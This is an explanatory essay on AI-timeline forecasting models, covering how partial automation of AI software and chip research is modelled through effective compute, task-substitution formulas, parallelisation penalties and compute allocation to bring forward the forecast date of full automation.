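# How partial automation of AI software and chip research brings forward full automation

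## How a forecast of full automation counts AI that already does part of the research

A forecast of full automation is an estimate of the year in which AI will be able to do every task in some set, such as all the tasks of AI research or all the cognitive work in the world economy. Earlier forecasts treated AI progress as the result of human research and money alone, with no speedup from AI itself. Several forecasting models published since 2023 include that speedup. In these models, AI that can do a fifth or half of a researcher's tasks already makes research faster, so AI that can do all of them arrives sooner. How much sooner depends on assumptions about research, chips and money, and forecasters disagree about most of them.

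### Effective compute and a forecast without AI's help

During a training run, computers adjust an AI system's parameters through an enormous number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Using more FLOP has generally produced more capable AI, but better algorithms help too. Studies that the research organisation Epoch AI collected for its model *GATE* (2025) found that the computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. Forecasters combine both effects in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same number of FLOP provides ten times as much effective compute.

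Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, broke the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because these three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson guessed that once investors realize what AI is worth, software efficiency would grow about 31% a year, while FLOP per dollar and worldwide spending on FLOP would each double about every three years, which is roughly 23% a year. These rates sum to 77% a year, compounded continuously, or about 0.33 factors of ten. Davidson's own figure is a little higher, about 0.4 factors of ten a year, and he expects chip progress to speed up over time. Growth is temporarily faster at the start, nearer 0.7 factors of ten a year, because the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's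 AI chips and a company can raise that share quickly.

Davidson's best guess was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times (four factors of ten) as much effective compute as training AI that can do only 20% of them, though he thought anything from one to eight factors of ten plausible. He admits that the evidence is thin. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models, took about 300 times more training computation, and two more jumps of that size would take about five factors of ten. A highly speculative extrapolation from brain size and IQ gives about two factors of ten.

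Covering four factors of ten at an average of 0.5 a year takes eight years. Covering two would take only two or three years, because the temporary boost would account for the first.

The eight-year baseline assumes that AI keeps improving and investors respond to the improvement, but humans do all the research. Davidson compares this to a world in which companies build AI systems but use them only for demos.

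### What changes when AI does some of the research

When AI takes over some of the research tasks, people spend their time on the tasks that remain, and the research speeds up. Effective compute then grows faster, so the next AI can take over a larger share of the tasks, which speeds up the research again. Full automation still requires the same increase in effective compute, but that increase takes less time.

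Suppose, for illustration, that progress runs at the baseline speed over the first of the four factors of ten, then at 1.25 times that speed over the second, 1.5 times over the third and twice over the fourth. The four stretches take 2, 1.6, 1.3 and 1 years, or just under six in all instead of eight. Most of the saving comes late, when AI does the most. In Davidson's full simulation, which has more bottlenecks than his toy calculation, the crossing takes about 12 years on human effort alone and about 5 with AI's help.

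The example simplifies by speeding up everything at once. AI can raise each of the three factors by a different route, which forecasters call a loop.

In the software loop, better AI improves algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds AI systems that enlarge it further. This loop is the shortest because nobody has to build a factory, and a better algorithm works on every chip a company already owns. The need for data and for computation to test ideas slows the loop.

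In the hardware loop, better AI helps engineers improve chips, so a dollar buys more FLOP, and the extra computation trains better AI. This loop is slower because an improved design applies only to chips that companies buy from then on.

In the spending loop, AI that does useful work raises a company's revenue or a country's output, and part of the gain pays for more computation and research. In Davidson's model, if AI lifts economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster. Forethought, a research organisation, instead divides the physical side into a chip technology loop and a chip production loop.

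AI's effect on the growth of effective compute depends heavily on which factor it speeds up. On Davidson's figures, doubling the growth of software efficiency from 31% to 62% a year, with nothing else changed, raises the growth of effective compute from 77% to 108% a year, an increase of only 1.4 times.

### The rule from growth economics

To predict a date, a forecast also needs a rule for how much progress a given amount of research produces. In these forecasts, the rule comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, which goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones.

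In semi-endogenous growth theory, progress comes from research input, so more researchers or more research money speed it up. Progress also gets harder over time because people find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Growth therefore slows if the number of researchers is fixed, and stays steady only if research effort keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that find this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research inside the model but in the long run depends on something outside it, usually a growing population of researchers.

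Davidson's 31% for software comes from this rule. He expected cumulative spending on software research to grow 25% a year, and his fit to past data, which he calls shaky, found that efficiency doubled 1.25 times for each doubling of that spending.

AI changes this because part of the research input now comes from the technology that the research improves. Whether this feedback is enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for the case where it is enough, so that progress keeps speeding up even with human labour and physical computation held fixed. Below that threshold, acceleration from the feedback loop alone eventually dies out.

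Partial automation can make the forecast date of full automation years earlier even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. In these models, companies keep hiring people and buying chips, and a weak loop still adds to the resulting progress. So even if the loops would die out on their own, it doesn't follow that a forecast can leave out partial automation.

### The models and their finish lines

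Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set the pattern for later forecasts by estimating the computation needed to train transformative AI from biological quantities, such as the computation of the human brain. She spread most of her probability over several such anchors and, according to Epoch AI's summary of the draft, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. In her model, algorithms and chips improve at steady exponential rates, with no loop in which AI automates research and speeds up that improvement.

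Davidson made two main changes to Cotra's framework, as he explains in a post on the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his version, research spending determines how fast algorithms and chips improve, and AI does a growing share of the research before it can do all of it. His Full Takeoff Model includes all three loops. The model's finish is when AI could readily automate 100% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably switch within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computation to replace everyone who does those tasks, so training one sufficiently capable system is not enough.

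Epoch AI's *GATE* is a model of the whole economy in which investors put money into chips and into hardware and software research. Efficiency grows with research spending, and the model does not count AI researchers separately. AI therefore feeds back into research through money. It takes over labour tasks, which raises output, and part of that output pays for more AI. Full automation in *GATE* means AI that can do essentially every task in the economy. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the assumptions a user chooses, not as its own forecasts.

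AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons instead of using biological anchors. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete about half the time. Two milestones matter for full automation. An Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff of an AI project. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, and so can do all of the project's software research. The model covers the software feedback loop in detail but, by its own account, omits automation of chip research and of the wider economy. According to the paper, Davidson's model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s once updated for the faster progress since 2023.

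These dates can change within months. In December, Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had brought his forward by a similar amount.

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model had too many parts. It has 33 parameters, and by his account one of them, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could shift the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His replacement, published in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has 8. It puts human staff and computation on fixed schedules, so software progress is the only feedback loop it models. In the model, AI approaches full automation of AI research and development but never reaches it, so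 Kwa forecasts when it will reach 99%. His median is 2032. Lifland's December median was also 2032, but for the automation of coding alone.

Two economics papers from 2026 focus less on dates than on the conditions under which the feedback loops would sustain themselves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in the others more productive, and derives a condition under which growth keeps speeding up. In its simple simulation, if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

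On Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of what AI models can do, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. I would not rely on the gap between 9% and 15%. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

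Every model here that has a feedback loop and produces a date also assumes that the automated share rises with effective compute. Kwa names the link between the two as one of the biggest uncertainties in his forecast. Davidson's reason for concern is that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of tasks with methods that can't automate more.

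### The order of the work

The forecaster first converts the share of research tasks that AI has automated into a research speed-up, which depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest. The forecaster then divides the available computation between training, experiments and running AI researchers, and estimates how much each further round of effort improves software efficiency and how far that efficiency can rise. For chips, the forecaster estimates how much AI contributes to chip design, how that affects the price of computation, and how long a new design takes to become installed hardware. The forecaster can then compare how much the software and hardware feedback loops each contribute before full automation. Running the model with the loops on and again with them off gives the timeline shift, the number of years that partial automation saves. Finally, the forecaster compares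 the speed-up the model implies for 2025 and 2026 with the one that researchers measured.

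## From a share of automated tasks to a faster research process

If AI does half of the tasks in AI research, the research could go twice as fast, eight times as fast or hardly any faster. The speedup depends on what people do with the hours that AI frees, and on how well plentiful AI work on some tasks makes up for scarce human work on the rest. Davidson and AI Futures Project both model this with a formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function.

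### The minimum and maximum gain

The CES function treats research as a long list of small tasks, such as debugging a training run or choosing the next experiment. Each task receives some amount of work x, and the function combines those amounts into total research work Y:

Y = (average of x^rho over all tasks)^(1/rho)

The exponent rho is the task substitutability. At rho = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, so extra work on one task fully makes up for missing work on another. When rho is negative, a neglected task limits the total no matter how much work the other tasks receive. Forecasters of AI research generally choose negative values.

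Before automation, L people spread themselves evenly over the tasks, so every task gets L and Y = L. When AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks, the people move to the remaining 1 − f, and each of those gets L/(1−f). If f is 50%, people do twice as much work as before on every task they still perform.

*Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's work, counts a task as automated only when AI can produce more of it than people currently do. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must write more than a billion equally useful ones before it replaces them. This threshold rises as automation proceeds, because people who no longer write emails move to other tasks, such as coding, and AI must then beat a larger human output there. If f is the share of tasks automated and L is the labor on each task before automation, every task ends up with at least L/(1−f), so labor per task grows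 by a factor of at least 1/(1−f).

AI can also do much more than keep up, since a company can run many copies of it. Suppose AI does k times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs. Then

gain = 1/(1−f) × [f × k^rho + (1−f)]^(1/rho)

With k = 1 the bracket equals 1 and the gain is the minimum. With rho negative, k^rho shrinks towards zero as k grows, which leaves only (1−f) inside the bracket. The gain therefore approaches a maximum:

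maximum gain = 1/(1−f)^(1−1/rho)

Davidson's best guess is rho = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The table compares that with rho = −2, the default for coding tasks in the AI Futures Model.

| Automated share f | Minimum gain | Maximum at rho = −2 | Maximum at rho = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |

At f = 50% and rho = −0.5, reaching the maximum gain of 8 would take unlimited AI. Ten times as much AI work per task gives a gain of 4.6, and a hundred times as much gives 6.6. Davidson still expects the real gain to be well above the minimum, because he thinks companies will spend heavily on running AI that speeds up hardware and software research.

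These figures measure research work per year. They don't measure how much faster AI improves over a decade, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

### What happens at the extremes of rho

As rho approaches zero from below, the exponent in the maximum grows without limit. At rho = −0.1 the exponent is 11, and automating half the tasks could multiply research work by up to 2,048. At rho = 0 the CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research work equals (AI work)^f × (human work)^(1−f) and has no maximum.

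*Takeoff speeds report* uses the Cobb-Douglas version because it is simpler to calculate with. In that version, AI's contribution to the growth of research work is f, the share of tasks automated, times the growth of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percentage points a year. Davidson expected the human effort in software research to grow by about 25% a year, so in this version AI starts to matter more than hiring at about 25% automation. He adds that bottlenecks would push that figure up somewhat.

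At the other extreme, where rho is very negative, the exponent falls to 1 and the maximum drops to the minimum. Extra AI work on automated tasks then adds nothing, and the only benefit of automation is that people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. This is the same rule as Amdahl's law in computer science, which limits how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR uses this extreme. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research and development in January 2026, which multiplies labour by 1.33 to 2. He says he chose zero substitution to be conservative, and he contrasts it with the AI Futures Model's −2. The choice between those two assumptions matters little at low automation. In the table, at f = 50%, zero substitution allows a labour gain of 2 times and −2 allows at most 2.8 times, while Davidson's −0.5 allows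 8 times.

### The weak-link argument

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve limit growth more than the tasks we do well. Charles Jones calls these hard-to-improve tasks weak links. The usual illustration of their argument is farming, where output per worker has risen enormously. Food has become a small part of the economy as a result, so another doubling of farm productivity would raise total output only slightly. Meanwhile, health care and education, where productivity has risen slowly, take up a growing share of spending.

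Suppose AI can write code, run experiments and summarise results in AI research, but people must still choose which experiments to run, and this makes up 10% of the work. If tasks don't substitute for each other at all, even an unlimited number of AI coders cannot speed up research more than tenfold. At that limit, the pace depends only on how fast people do their 10%, so making the AI better at the other 90% doesn't help.

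How much this limits a forecast depends on rho. At 90% automation, the speed-up is limited to 32 times if rho is −2 and 1,000 times if rho is −0.5, which is Davidson's value. Someone who accepts Davidson's value can therefore agree that weak links exist and still expect a very large speed-up before full automation.

The main reply is that the limit moves as f rises. Going from 90% to 95% automation doubles the minimum gain, and going from 95% to 97.5% doubles it again. In Kwa's model the automated share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, and the curve can be rearranged into a simple expression:

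1/(1−f) = 1 + (E/E½)^v

Here E is the effective compute of the best AI, E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly automation increases as E grows. Kwa assumed that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. Well past the halfway point, each tenfold increase in effective compute then multiplies the minimum gain by between 1.7 and 4.6. He also assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and physical computation 2.6-fold, for a combined thirteenfold. At that pace, the minimum gain would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 5.5 a year.

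So a model can predict very fast research even when every bottleneck remains. In most runs of Kwa's model, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, partly because computation and staff also grow, even though AI never does all the work and tasks never substitute for each other.

The reply fails if f, the share of tasks automated, stops rising, which is the danger Davidson saw in the history of work since 1700. If AI stalls at 80% of tasks and tasks can't substitute for one another, research can run at most five times as fast as before. In drawing his curve, Kwa assumes this won't happen. His reason is that once AI does over half of the work, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. That is plausible, but he offers it as an intuition, and there are no data yet on what happens near the top of the curve.

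Another objection from the same history is that all that automation never caused explosive economic growth. *Takeoff speeds report* answers that the effect on growth depends on how fast automation happens. Automating 90% of tasks should raise output per person at least tenfold, which works out to roughly 1% growth a year over 300 years but more than 20% a year over ten.

The report concedes more to the objection about new tasks. As machines take over old work, people invent work that machines can't do, and a fixed list of tasks leaves this out. Davidson suggests treating a new task as a new use of an existing task that AI hasn't automated. A forecaster who expects many new tasks can choose a more negative rho and include those tasks when estimating how capable AI must be to do everything. Davidson admits that the objection makes him trust the phrase "percentage of tasks" less.

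### Evidence for a value of rho

Davidson bases rho = −0.5 on empirical evidence that he calls only "weakly-relevant". He uses a similar method to estimate how far a shortage of machines and equipment would hold back an economy with unlimited AI workers, and calls the answer a wild guess. His full report puts that limit at about four times today's output, while his summary puts it at about six. When he varied each parameter between its conservative and aggressive values, the one for research bottlenecks had the sixth-largest effect on the speed of the transition to full automation. The compute needed to train fully capable AI had the largest.

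In July 2026, Kwa (2026) provided more direct evidence, using Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers had spent about half their time coding before AI and asked which degrees of substitution between coding and other research work could produce that increase.

If the two kinds of work had to be done in fixed proportions, an eightfold increase would be impossible. Even if coding were instant, researchers could at most double the other half of their work by spending all their time on it, and they would have no use for more than double the code. With slightly more substitution (rho of about −2.3), the eightfold increase becomes possible, but AI would have to make coding 114 times faster and researchers would spend 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa thinks 3.5% is implausibly low.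 He considers it reasonable that AI speeds up coding less than 23 times and that people still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which implies rho is −1 or higher.

This is a better kind of evidence than Davidson had, because it comes from AI research itself, but it depends on counting lines of code. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the true increase at Anthropic was closer to 4.4 times than 8, Kwa's equation and his 17% condition allow a rho as low as about −1.6. His method also assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most progress. If they write extra code because it has become fun, how they spend their time is weaker evidence of the code's value. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

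His estimate also concerns substitution between coding and everything else, so it can't establish how well one coding task substitutes for another, which the −2 in the AI Futures Model describes.

### Coding labour and research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model separates coding, which turns an idea into a working experiment, from research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results.

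Coding follows the CES function above, with rho = −2. People and AI systems divide the coding tasks in the most productive way. When AI first automates a task, it works somewhat faster than human coders, and it speeds up as effective compute grows. The automated share of coding again follows an S-shaped curve, which the developers set from their estimates of how much AI currently speeds up coding and how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

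Unlike Kwa's curve, theirs would level off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% at a definite level of capability. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but it has a large effect. Once AI can do every coding task, humans are no longer a bottleneck in coding, and the supply of coding labour depends only on how much AI the company can run. Coding labour then combines with experiment compute, which limits how much the extra coders help.

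The model treats research taste separately, as a multiplier on the value of experiments. The median human researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so the second researcher's choice of experiments yields 3.7 times as much progress. AI taste rises with effective compute, and AI takes over the judgements of anyone whose taste is worse than its own. The company's taste is the resulting average across everyone.

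A company might have five researchers whose tastes are 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 3, for an average of 1.36. An AI with a taste of 0.8 replaces only the weakest researcher and raises the average by 4%, to 1.42. At 1.5, the AI matches or beats four of the five, and the average is 1.8. Once the AI passes 3, it makes every decision, and the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's.

Davidson's model treats choosing experiments as another group of tasks that slow everything else until AI can do them. In the AI Futures Model, AI starts to help once its judgement is better than the weakest researcher's, but it helps little until its judgement approaches the best researcher's. Partial automation therefore speeds up research less in this model's early years. The AI Futures Project says that its December 2025 model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, in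 significant part because it predicts smaller speed-ups before that point.

The average is a weak part of this design because, at most research organisations, the few people with the best judgement choose directions for everyone else, so they should count for more than their share of the headcount. If they do, an AI that replaces the weakest judges adds even less than the model estimates, and one that overtakes the leaders adds more. Kwa's model leaves out taste. He sees early forms of taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires, and he notes that the AI Futures Model needs about six more parameters to describe it.

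### The parallelisation penalty

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the rate of progress. Two teams may run the same experiment without knowing it. Researchers working at the same time also try ideas they would have dropped after seeing each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and forecasters represent it with an exponent, lambda. If research effort is X, the effective input is X^lambda.

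The *Takeoff speeds report* puts lambda at roughly two-thirds, so doubling the number of workers multiplies effective input by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. This penalty applies to adding workers but not to making them faster. A thousand people working for a year supply 1,000^(2/3), or 100, units of effective input. One worker who thinks a thousand times faster supplies 1,000 units, because they do a thousand years of work in sequence and can learn from each result before starting on the next. Davidson uses this to estimate a tenfold productivity advantage for AI that runs very fast.

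A forecaster therefore has to decide whether AI mostly adds parallel workers or mostly makes each person quicker. If it mostly adds parallel workers, the penalty applies to the whole gain from the task model. At rho = −0.5, a gain of 2 to 8 times becomes 1.6 to 4 times when f = 50%, and a gain of 4 to 64 times becomes 2.5 to 16 times when f = 75%. If AI mostly makes each person quicker, less of the gain disappears. The AI Futures Model applies a harsher lambda of 0.5 to coding labour, which turns a fourfold increase in coding into a twofold one.

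Kwa allows even lower exponents for the effect of labour on research, from about 0.1 to 0.35, so if AI did half the work and doubled the effective workforce, research would go only 7% to 27% faster. These exponents combine the parallelisation penalty with the large weight his model gives to computation, so they aren't pure values of lambda. Even so, two forecasters can agree on f and rho and still disagree widely about the speed-up. Davidson ranks the parallelisation penalty third in importance for the speed of the transition and the bottleneck parameter sixth.

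A forecaster who changes lambda must also change r, the returns to research, to fit the same historical data. If software efficiency grew 1.25% for every 1% growth in research effort, as in Davidson's fit, r is 1.25 with no penalty and about 1.9 with lambda at two-thirds. The two settings give the same forecast as long as effort keeps growing steadily. But if effort suddenly starts growing faster, as it would when AI takes on more research, the penalty lengthens the delay before progress catches up, and full automation comes later.

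### Mistakes in measuring the automated share

AI's share of the code can be much higher than f. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's lines, and coding was half of the job before AI. Then f is at most 0.45, and at that value the task model gives a research gain of at least 1.8 times. A forecaster who mistakenly set f = 0.9 would get a gain of at least ten times. The true f may be even lower than 0.45, because some of the code doesn't replace work people did before. Kwa describes colleagues at METR using AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such code raises AI's share of the lines without freeing anyone's time.

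The same caution applies to the amount of code. Kwa calculates that producing eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive if coding was half the job. This estimate barely changes when he varies how easily coding can substitute for other work. Stronger bottlenecks reduce the benefit of faster coding, but they also imply that AI must have sped up coding more to produce the observed output. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding and that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code.

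Another mistake is to leave the weights unstated. Davidson measures a task's 2020 value by what people earned doing it, and an analogous rule covers research. Weighting by hours can give a very different answer. Suppose planning experiments accounts for 20% of researchers' hours but 40% of their pay, because senior people do most of it. If AI does everything except the planning, f is 80% by hours, which gives a minimum gain of 5, and 60% by pay, which gives a minimum gain of 2.5.

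The date at which the weights are measured also matters. Suppose coding takes half of all hours, and AI automates coding that used to take 40% of all hours. People then divide their time among the remaining 60% of the work, and coding fills about 17% of their day. If AI then automates the rest of the coding, a forecaster who adds 17% to 40% gets f = 57% and a minimum gain of 2.3. The correct figure is 50%, for a gain of 2, because the leftover coding was only 10% of the original work.

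Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than work in general, so AI that can do 20% of the economy's tasks might already do 40% of AI research.

Finally, the minimum gain of 1/(1−f) holds only if the people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones. Davidson acknowledges that his model assumes they move immediately. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks and only half of the freed people find useful work on the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then gets 1.5 times as much human work as before instead of twice as much, and the minimum gain drops from 2 to 1.5. If nobody moves, it drops to 1, and any speed-up has to come from AI doing more on its tasks than people did.

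Davidson thinks this delay matters most where AI replaces whole jobs, and less where AI does part of each job and the same person does the rest. He expects the move from 20% to full automation to take about 30% longer than in his simulations, partly because of such delays and partly because of slow deployment and the effort of gathering data.

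## Dividing compute between training, experiments and AI researchers

AI researchers need chips to run on. So do the experiments they design and the training runs that turn good ideas into better AI. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among these uses.

The company can immediately double the effective compute for its next AI by raising the training run's share of its chips from 10% to 20%, but it can't keep doing this for long, because the share can't go above 100%. Chips used for experiments test new algorithms, and the successful algorithms raise software efficiency, which helps every later training run. Chips used to run AI researchers supply labour, such as writing code and interpreting results. The company also uses chips to serve customers, whose payments help it buy more chips.

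Suppose software efficiency doubles once a year, and using the extra 10% of chips for experiments would raise the pace to 1.25 doublings a year. The company would gain an extra quarter of a doubling each year. It would take four years to match the one doubling that the larger training run gives at once, and after that, using the chips for experiments would give more.

### How the models set the shares

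Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses rules of thumb to divide up the world's AI chips. He assumes that investors realise what AI is worth when it could readily automate about 6% of the economy's tasks, and that spending then shifts towards AI development. The largest training run's share of the world's computation then grows about threefold a year, or tenfold about every two years, until it reaches a cap. In 2023 he estimated that the share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that by 2030 it could grow only by a further factor of 10 to 100. A few years after investors react, the largest run uses about 10% of the world's computation.

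The share of the world's computation that runs AI for software research also rises quickly, to a cap of about 20%. Davidson calls his investment assumptions "hacky" because he doesn't model companies' incentives to spend.

He found that companies rarely lack the chips to run enough AI workers, because training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it. His best guesses were that training AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that running one copy takes 10^16 FLOP a second. If training lasts about four months (10^7 seconds), the chips do the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP a second, enough to run about 10 trillion copies, as he also calculated. By comparison, only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI systems. On the same assumptions, the chips that trained an AI able to do just 20% of tasks (10^32 FLOP) could run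 a billion copies.

This abundance depends on training requiring a lot of compute. If 10^28 FLOP were enough to train fully capable AI, the same calculation would give only 100,000 copies. Davidson accepts that below this level there may be too few copies to speed up research much.

Companies can also use spare chips to make up for a smaller training run. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Including this effect brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

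In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides computation between training and running AI to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. More training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and running more copies gets more work done on each task. The planner can also let AI think for longer. Multiplying the computation per task by ι multiplies the effective compute of the training run by ι^(1/m), where m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase makes an AI trained with 10^30 FLOP as capable as one trained with 10^31. The increase has an upper limit, so longer thinking can't make up for a training run that is far too small.

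Software research in *GATE* depends only on spending, so experiments use no chips and a chip shortage never directly delays testing an idea. Users who expect research to hit bottlenecks can lower the exponent on research spending.

The AI Futures Model divides a company's chips in fixed percentages between training, experiments and automated coders. Its developers considered letting the company choose the best split, but had trouble defining "best". If the aim is the highest effective compute at the end of the year, the company should put all its chips into experiments until a certain day and then move them all into training. They thought such deadlines looked unnatural.

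Experiment compute and coding labour then combine in a CES function with a rho of about −0.16, which makes them weak complements. The model discounts extra experiment compute less than extra coding labour, so ten times as much compute counts as 4.5 times as much. The AI Futures Project says that adding experiment compute to the model made the predicted automation of coding about a year later than in its previous model, which had labour as the only input to software progress.

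### The best split for research

Set aside the chips for training and for customers, and suppose that the rest produce research input according to

research input = K^0.4 × E^0.6

where K is the compute running AI researchers and E is experiment compute. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, with rho at 0. The company has the best split when moving one more chip in either direction adds nothing. An extra unit of K adds 0.4/K of the current research input, and an extra unit of E adds 0.6/E. These are equal when K and E are in the ratio 40:60.

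A split slightly different from the best one reduces research input only a little. A 50:50 split gives 2% less research input than the best split, a 20:80 split gives 10% less, and a 10:90 split gives 27% less.

An unbalanced split reduces research input more if the inputs are complements, because plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. With the same weights and a rho of −1, the best split is 45:55, and a 10:90 split gives 58% less research input than that.

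The value of rho matters even more as AI improves. Suppose better software lets each chip run ten or a hundred times as many AI researchers, and the company reallocates its chips each time. The table shows the best share of chips to give AI researchers and how much research input has grown since the start.

| Relationship between AI researchers and experiments | At the start | 10 times as many researchers per chip | 100 times as many |
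|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (rho = −1) | 45% | 21%, input up 2.1 times | 8%, input up 2.8 times |
| Cobb-Douglas (rho = 0) | 40% | 40%, input up 2.5 times | 40%, input up 6.3 times |
| Substitutes (rho = 0.5) | 31% | 82%, input up 3.8 times | 98%, input up 31 times |

If researchers and experiments are complements, the company moves chips away from AI researchers as they take less compute to run, and research input never rises above 3.3 times its starting level. If they are substitutes, the company almost stops running experiments.

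While automation is partial, the best split depends on how much work human staff do. Suppose people supply as much research labour as AI could supply using half of the chips, and AI work substitutes perfectly for theirs. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, the best share for AI researchers falls from 40% to 10%, because people already supply most of the labour. A company that gives few chips to AI researchers may therefore be dividing its compute well.

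AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, projects that a leading company will spend 5–10% of its compute on running AI researchers, 35% on experiments and 20% on generating synthetic training data. Experiments would therefore get at least 3.5 times as much compute as AI researchers.

### What four laboratories' choices imply

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on what AI companies bought to try to measure how well researchers and compute substitute for each other. The 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

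They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−rho). Values above 1 mean the two inputs are substitutes, values below 1 mean they are complements, and 0 means a company must use them in fixed proportions. The method assumes companies do their research as cheaply as they can. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

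Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and training compute and chip rental prices from public estimates. For wages, they used the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and job postings and salary websites elsewhere. They had no yearly figures for research compute. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year.

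Their baseline version uses the raw amount of research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, the two inputs are strong substitutes.

The other version assumes that researchers need tests close to the size of the models they are trying to improve. As models grow, the same amount of compute runs fewer such tests. Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor x for how well small tests predict large ones. In this version they estimate σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

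The versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A growing share is a sign of substitutes if the input is getting relatively cheaper, and of complements if it is getting relatively more expensive.

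Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The baseline has better data. But if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

They reran both versions several ways. Leaving out 2024, when AI may already have been helping researchers, gave σ values of 2.64 and −0.13. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gave 2.30 and −0.01. The baseline estimate varies more than they suggest when they call the results qualitatively similar in every case. With data from 2020 onwards, its σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. With a different calculation of compute prices, it is 0.89, which makes the inputs mild complements.

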